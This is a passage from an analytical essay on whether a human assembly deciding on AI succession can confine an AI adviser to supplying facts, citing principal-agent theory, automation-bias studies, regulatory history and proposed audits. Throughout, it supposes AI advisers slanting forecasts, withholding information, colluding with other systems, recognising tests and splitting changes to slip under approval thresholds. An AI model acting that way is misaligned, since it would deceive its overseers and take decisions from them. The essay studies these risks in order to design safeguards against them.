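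This view suits L better than S, because its supporters expect humans to stay involved and perhaps to take back control. It also matters for advice, because a system with minimal goals would have less reason to press for any option. But the adviser would have to decide what counted as minimal. Even a modest goal such as preventing a war could lead it to seek control of every army, if that were the safest method. The assembly would have to list the fields and methods it allowed, as it would for any limited transfer.

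The strongest moral objection to the bar is that, if AI systems have moral status, barring them from speaking or voting on their own future may wrong them, even if the bar protects everyone else. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has some kind of moral status. The objection does not depend on whether AI systems would decide well.

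## Whether the roles can be kept apart in practice

An adviser that may neither recommend nor vote has no formal power over the assembly. It could still determine the outcome if members could not judge its forecasts and drafts for themselves and accepted them.

### Formal and real authority

A board of directors has formal authority over a company's managers, meaning the right to decide. If the directors approve whatever the managers suggest, the managers have real authority, meaning effective control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how this happens when the managers know more than the board.

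The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects to propose. At first, all the projects look alike to both. The principal then learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e.

- The principal finds out. She picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposes.
- Only the agent finds out. He proposes the project he likes best, and she approves it because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly. The probability of this is (1 − E) × e.
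- Neither finds out, and they do nothing.

Suppose the assembly's members can judge a proposal for themselves 5% of the time, and the adviser has an informed proposal 90% of the time. Members then make 5% of decisions themselves. The adviser, though it has no vote, in effect makes about 86% (0.95 × 0.9). The remaining decisions, nearly 10%, are delayed because nobody knows enough. The adviser's share would fall below half only if members could judge at least about 45% of proposals for themselves.

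The adviser's real authority does no harm when it and the members would choose the same proposal. If they would agree 80% of the time, the adviser's control changes the result in about 17% of all cases (0.855 × 0.2). That could be acceptable in return for its knowledge when the question is how to schedule ships, but not when one of those cases might be S.

The agent in this model recommends a project, which the bar on advocacy would forbid. An adviser that obeyed the bar would have less than 86% control, because members could apply different values to the same forecast and reach different conclusions. But it could still slant the forecast or select true facts that helped one side, and members who can judge only 5% of proposals would rarely notice.

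In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the principal can safely approve everything only because the agent's favourite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. In a footnote, they add a project that would cause her a loss. If she can verify what the agent tells her, she should then approve nothing until he has given her information that rules out the harmful project. The assembly is in this second position, since S could be much worse than D. It could refuse to consider S until it had checkable evidence against the worst outcomes. For claims that nobody can check, such as those about the successors' experiences, this rule would amount to refusing S.

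In the model, a better adviser also makes members less careful. The principal's gain from checking is proportional to 1 − αe, where α is the share of her best possible result that she gets from the agent's favourite project. If α is 80%, raising e from 50% to 90% cuts this factor from 0.6 to 0.28, and because checking takes effort, she does less of it.

The agent may also prefer that the principal stay ignorant. If he has information that would make her investigation easier, he gains from sharing it only if β, the share of his best result that he would still get if she chose for herself, is greater than e, the probability that he has an informed proposal. So an adviser with an informed proposal 90% of the time would help members understand the question only if it expected their own choice to be more than 90% as good, by its standards, as the one it could steer them to. An adviser with no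 preferences about the outcome would not have this motive to withhold information.

Aghion and Tirole find that an agent has more real authority when the principal has too many decisions to make, must make them urgently or shares oversight with others. All of this could happen to the assembly. If one of its 300 members spent a month checking a forecast, the other 299 would benefit as much as she did, so each member has a reason to leave the checking to someone else. Members who waited for the adviser's report before doing any research could also run out of time, just as outside examiners who get involved only when a thesis arrives usually have to accept it. The assembly could pay small groups of members to investigate one topic each, starting before the adviser reports.

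### How often people override AI advice

Aghion and Tirole assume that a principal who can judge a proposal always relies on her own judgement. Experiments suggest that people often follow incorrect AI advice even when they could have spotted the mistake.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong and let them consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it about three times in four and overrode it about one time in five. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with a correct chatbot than with none, and 15 points lower with an incorrect one. Paying people for right answers and telling them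 how they had done did not remove the pattern.

Anyone can check such puzzles with a minute's thought, so these people's failure to check came more from a lack of inclination than a lack of ability. Participants in an online study also have little at stake, and assembly members would presumably try harder.

Experts with more at stake do better, but they still make mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. If members of the assembly resembled the least experienced radiologists, as most would on questions about AI, a wrong forecast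 would mislead most of them.

People also reject good advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination did worse than AI alone when AI was better than people, but it beat both when people were better than AI.

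If an AI adviser forecasts better than the members, their review will therefore probably make its honest forecasts less accurate. The review is worth that loss only if it catches forecasts that the adviser has slanted to suit itself. These experiments provide little evidence of how well review would catch such forecasts, because the AI systems in them had no stake in the answer.

People may defend their values better than their factual beliefs. Participants in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues did not give significantly more or less of their lottery prize after talking to an AI system. The assembly's question involves both values and facts, and a member who would never let an AI adviser tell her whether humans matter might still accept its estimate of the chance that they survive.

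People may also override an AI less often as they gain experience with it. Anthropic reports that new users of its programming tool are less likely than others to give Claude full freedom to act. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude's longest uninterrupted stretches of work in the tool nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This trust may be sensible if users have learned where the tool is reliable, but trust built on tasks where an AI has no stake is a poor reason to trust its advice about its own replacement.

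### What American regulators learned

The United States has tried on a large scale to separate supplying facts from making decisions. In the 1970s and early 1980s, critics accused regulators of adjusting their estimates of a chemical's danger to fit the rules they wanted. Congress asked for a study of whether a separate institution should make the estimates, and the National Research Council responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book.

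The council divided the work into risk assessment and risk management. Assessment means establishing whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of it people are exposed to, and the overall risk. Management means weighing that risk against costs, practicality and politics, and choosing what to do. The council recommended that agencies keep the two clearly distinct, but it opposed moving assessment to another institution because it feared that assessors cut off from regulators would cause delays and answer questions nobody needed answered.

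The council knew that assessment involves value judgements. Assessors must estimate, for instance, the effect of a small dose on people from the effect of a large dose on rats, and the science seldom settles how to do it. The council therefore asked agencies to write guidelines for such choices before individual cases came up. The assembly could likewise decide, before the trial begins, what counts as an AI system "overruling" a port's managers, while nobody yet knows which side the definition will help. It could also adopt a cautious default, such as assuming that AI systems might refuse to hand back control until tests give good evidence that they would not.

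Later reports from the council allowed more contact between the two jobs. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that a summary of risk should fit the decision it serves, and that the people affected should help frame the questions from the start. *Science and Decisions* (2009) recommended that agencies identify the available options first and then assess the risk under each. It kept the distinction between assessment and management. Managers could help shape the questions, but their preferences should not improperly influence the results.

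The assembly could borrow that division, but it faces the opposite danger. The American reformers worried mostly that officials would corrupt the scientists advising them, whereas the assembly would worry that its adviser would corrupt the members. More conversation between regulators and scientists made assessments more useful, but more conversation with an AI adviser that has a stake in the decision would also give the AI more chances to influence members.

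### Decisions made before any vote

Separating the roles matters only if the assembly still has a choice to make. Developers already use AI systems to help build new ones, and the goals and abilities of possible successors may take shape in that work long before anyone votes.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Led" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area the company measured.

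Anthropic produced the figure from its own internal records, such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Two readings six months apart are also too few to show where the trend will go.

The company's figures on oversight are at least as relevant to real authority. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of their decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards, flagging around 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passing about 50 to people. Most flagged transcripts may be harmless, but the human reviewers depend on AI systems to decide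 which ones they see.

Human attention is already scarce at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at the company spend about 80% of their sessions waiting for human input. An obvious way for a company under competitive pressure to remove these waits is to review less. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded principal loses control this way while keeping the right to decide.

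Outsiders have begun to check how fast AI development is going. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed Anthropic's staff, reviewed internal data, and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he had reached many of the same conclusions. In his summary of METR's findings, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but the pace could by default accelerate further.

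OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that the evidence on such automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Recent laws that require some transparency from leading developers do not focus on this automation.

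None of this amounts to succession, because people still supervise the work and choose its aims. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control, and that how people secure, monitor and shape AI systems would matter much more if those systems could build their own successors. By the time an assembly met, AI systems might have designed the candidates for S, run their safety tests and written the tools for inspecting them. Members could still vote freely, but most of what they knew about S would come from AI systems with a stake in the decision.

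The same process could change what D means. Delay formally gives AI systems no new authority, but companies could keep delegating more of their research to them while the assembly waited. If the assembly wanted D to keep its options open, it would also have to limit some of that delegation, starting with the approval of new models. The recusal rules would already exclude any model with a stake from those approvals.

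### Rules borrowed from administrative law

Legislatures have long dealt with advisers and officials who know more than they do. Caputo compares AI systems to government agencies, which have more expertise than the legislature that creates them and may drift from the purpose it gave them. He draws several lessons from the law that controls agencies, and calls his analysis preliminary.

One way to keep the roles apart is to limit what can be delegated. The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially clear when it delegates a very important question. By analogy, Caputo suggests that people might reserve some parts of AI governance, such as the thresholds for critical risks or the rules for autonomous weapons. Humans would design these themselves or closely instruct and oversee the AI systems that did. Full succession would belong on any such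 list. Clear instructions also matter for limited transfers of power, because a vague instruction to keep the ports safe could be used to justify controlling the police.

U.S. courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of the laws that empower them, because the Supreme Court decided that this deference gave agencies too much autonomy. Likewise, an AI adviser should not decide what its own role permits. If it is unclear whether a statement would count as advocacy, a human clerk should decide.

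Agencies must also give reasons for their decisions. Judges often cannot tell whether an agency was right about a pesticide, but they can check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons instead of inventing a justification afterwards. Caputo thinks AI systems could face the same duty. He suggests that methods for reading a model's internal workings, or for monitoring its step-by-step reasoning, might even give a fuller guarantee than judges get from human officials.

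Keeping the roles apart depends on methods that may not be reliable by the time the assembly needs them. A fluent system can write a plausible reason for almost any conclusion, so the stated reasons alone prove little. Staff could test them by removing the evidence the adviser claimed to rely on and asking again. If its forecast did not change, that evidence was probably not the reason for it.

Before making a rule, an agency must also notify the people concerned and let them comment, partly because they may know things that the officials do not. Dockworkers, for instance, might know that managers had stopped giving the port's AI systems any order they expected the systems to refuse, which would make a low count of refusals misleading. The assembly would need to confirm that people wrote the comments, since AI systems could write thousands in a day.

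Two of Caputo's examples include human ratification. When an AI company sets the thresholds that trigger a full safety evaluation, AI systems could do much of the research, but an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the result. AI could also allocate a company's limited resources for testing systems for dangers, with humans approving very large changes.

This kind of approval would protect the assembly very little if the approver could judge only one proposal in twenty, because the rest would pass on trust. Requiring approval only for large changes would give the approver less to review, but a system could split a 50% shift into ten 5% shifts. The threshold should therefore apply to the total change since a human last examined the whole arrangement.

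### Testing the safeguards

The assembly could use different AI systems to forecast the consequences of delay, draft versions of L and audit the port's logs. The same system would then no longer both forecast those consequences and draft the alternative to delay. Using systems from competing companies would also help to expose loyalty to one developer.

The arrangement would miss a slant that all the systems share, and Kauk's results suggest a shared slant is likely. If three systems each miss a kind of error half the time, all three miss it in 12.5% of cases when their mistakes are independent, but in up to 50% when they share a blind spot. The systems might also cooperate if each expected to gain from S.

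Another safeguard is to repeat the work with the adviser's stake reversed. Staff could ask it to forecast twice how humans would fare under S, once assuming that its own descendants would be the successors and once assuming that it would be retired and a rival's systems would be the successors. If its probability that humans would fare well fell from 60% in the first forecast to 45% in the second, something other than the evidence about humans might be affecting the answer. The test's designers would have to make the two sets of successors otherwise identical, or the adviser could reasonably give different answers. Trabelsi and colleagues used the same logic when they swapped job titles and left the rest of the record unchanged.

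If the adviser's answers differed, that would be a good reason to stop using it for that question, but it would not show whether the right answer was 45%, 60% or something else. Identical answers would prove less, because the adviser might not believe the premise or might recognise the test, as Claude models sometimes appeared to do in Finke and Casper's study. The swap would also miss a general preference for AI systems over humans, because AI systems take over in both versions. Only a version in which humans kept control under the same conditions could detect that preference, and for full succession that version describes a different decision.

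Human teams could redo a sample of the adviser's work. Suppose it makes 500 factual claims, ten of them distorted, and a team checks 50 at random. The team has about a 65% chance of finding at least one distorted claim. If the adviser distorts only the claim that matters most, the chance falls to 10%. The team should check every claim that could change the result and sample the rest. The team should also work without seeing the adviser's answer, because wrong suggestions have misled even experienced radiologists.

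Outside reviewers can also accept a conclusion while finding the original evidence for it too weak. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be very low. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers say they would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. They accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including their own evaluations.

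The usefulness of such a review depends on what reviewers can see and what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, and McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could worsen the danger that METR was studying. But the public then has to trust either the developer or the reviewer. The assembly could let its own human experts see the full evidence under a duty of secrecy and have them state publicly whether it supports the conclusions.

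Published criteria would stop the adviser or the staff from changing a standard once they knew the result. Data from Anthropic's automation measure, for example, could support the headline that AI leads 26% of the work, that it collaborates on or leads more than 90% of it, or that it does none of it autonomously. All three are accurate, but they would give members very different impressions. If the assembly had chosen the category in advance, nobody could pick the most convenient one afterwards. Publishing the criteria has the same drawback as publishing members' thresholds, so people other than the adviser would have to do the measuring.

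Two AI advocates openly arguing opposite sides would expose errors that at least one of them had a reason to attack, but not errors that helped both or that neither could recognise.

Each of these safeguards needs someone who is competent to judge the adviser and independent of it. If such a person exists, several safeguards together would catch much more than any one alone. Otherwise, more AI checks mostly add parties with a stake in the decision.

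### The argument that separation fails

An AI adviser is useful to the assembly because it knows things that members do not. On those subjects, members cannot tell a sound forecast from a slanted one, so they have to accept it, ignore it or ask another AI system. Restricting the adviser's role limits how it can contribute but does not make members less dependent on it.

The problem also grows as AI improves. If the adviser had an informed proposal 99% of the time and members could judge only 1% of proposals, the adviser would in effect decide about 98% of cases (0.99 × 0.99). Any full succession would presumably come late in that process, when the advisers were strongest and the human experts had had the least practice, so the separation would work better for minor decisions than for the one it was meant to protect.

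Formal separation could even do harm by making a bad decision look better. A nation that openly let an AI system choose would know to scrutinize that system. But if an assembly of 300 people voted after a year of hearings, the public might accept the result as a human decision even though the AI system had supplied most of the reasons. The members would have their own reputations at stake and might defend the choice long after doubts appeared. On this argument, an honest assembly should either exclude AI systems completely or admit that it is handing the decision to them.

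### The argument for an imperfect separation

Separation does not need to work equally well for all three options. Members could accept advice they cannot check only when the decision is reversible. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, in which an agent acts without prior approval and the principal steps in only if the loss is larger than the cost of reversing the decision. They compare it to a president whom a legislature can impeach. A limited transfer with a working way to end it fits this pattern, so the adviser could have real authority over most of the transfer's details without the adviser's mistakes becoming permanent.

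For S, members could insist on judging the main evidence themselves. On the earlier figures, they could then approve at most five of 100 proposals for S, and only if they thought those five were good. They would turn down the other 95, including some that deserved to pass. An adviser that wanted S would lose most of its real authority over that choice, because members who could not judge the evidence would delay S instead of approving it. They would lose years of benefit, but could partly make up for this by using the time to train experts and build better tests.

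Restricting an AI adviser's role makes improper influence easier to detect, even if it doesn't fully prevent it. An adviser that can recommend or vote for the option it prefers may not need to say anything false. An adviser limited to supplying facts, forecasts and drafts has to distort them to get its way, and an auditor might catch each distortion. A capable adviser could still hide a slant in what it chooses to emphasize, but it would have to do so consistently across many questions while human teams redid part of its work.

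Members who only approve proposals lose skill. The restricted role would slow that loss because they would still have to turn forecasts into decisions. American regulators kept the distinction between assessing and managing risk even after decades of evidence that values enter into both, because it still helped them ask who had made which choice.

Much depends on whether delay gives members time to learn. If AI systems take over more of the research while the assembly waits, members may understand the possible successors less each year, even if they are careful not to vote for any of them.
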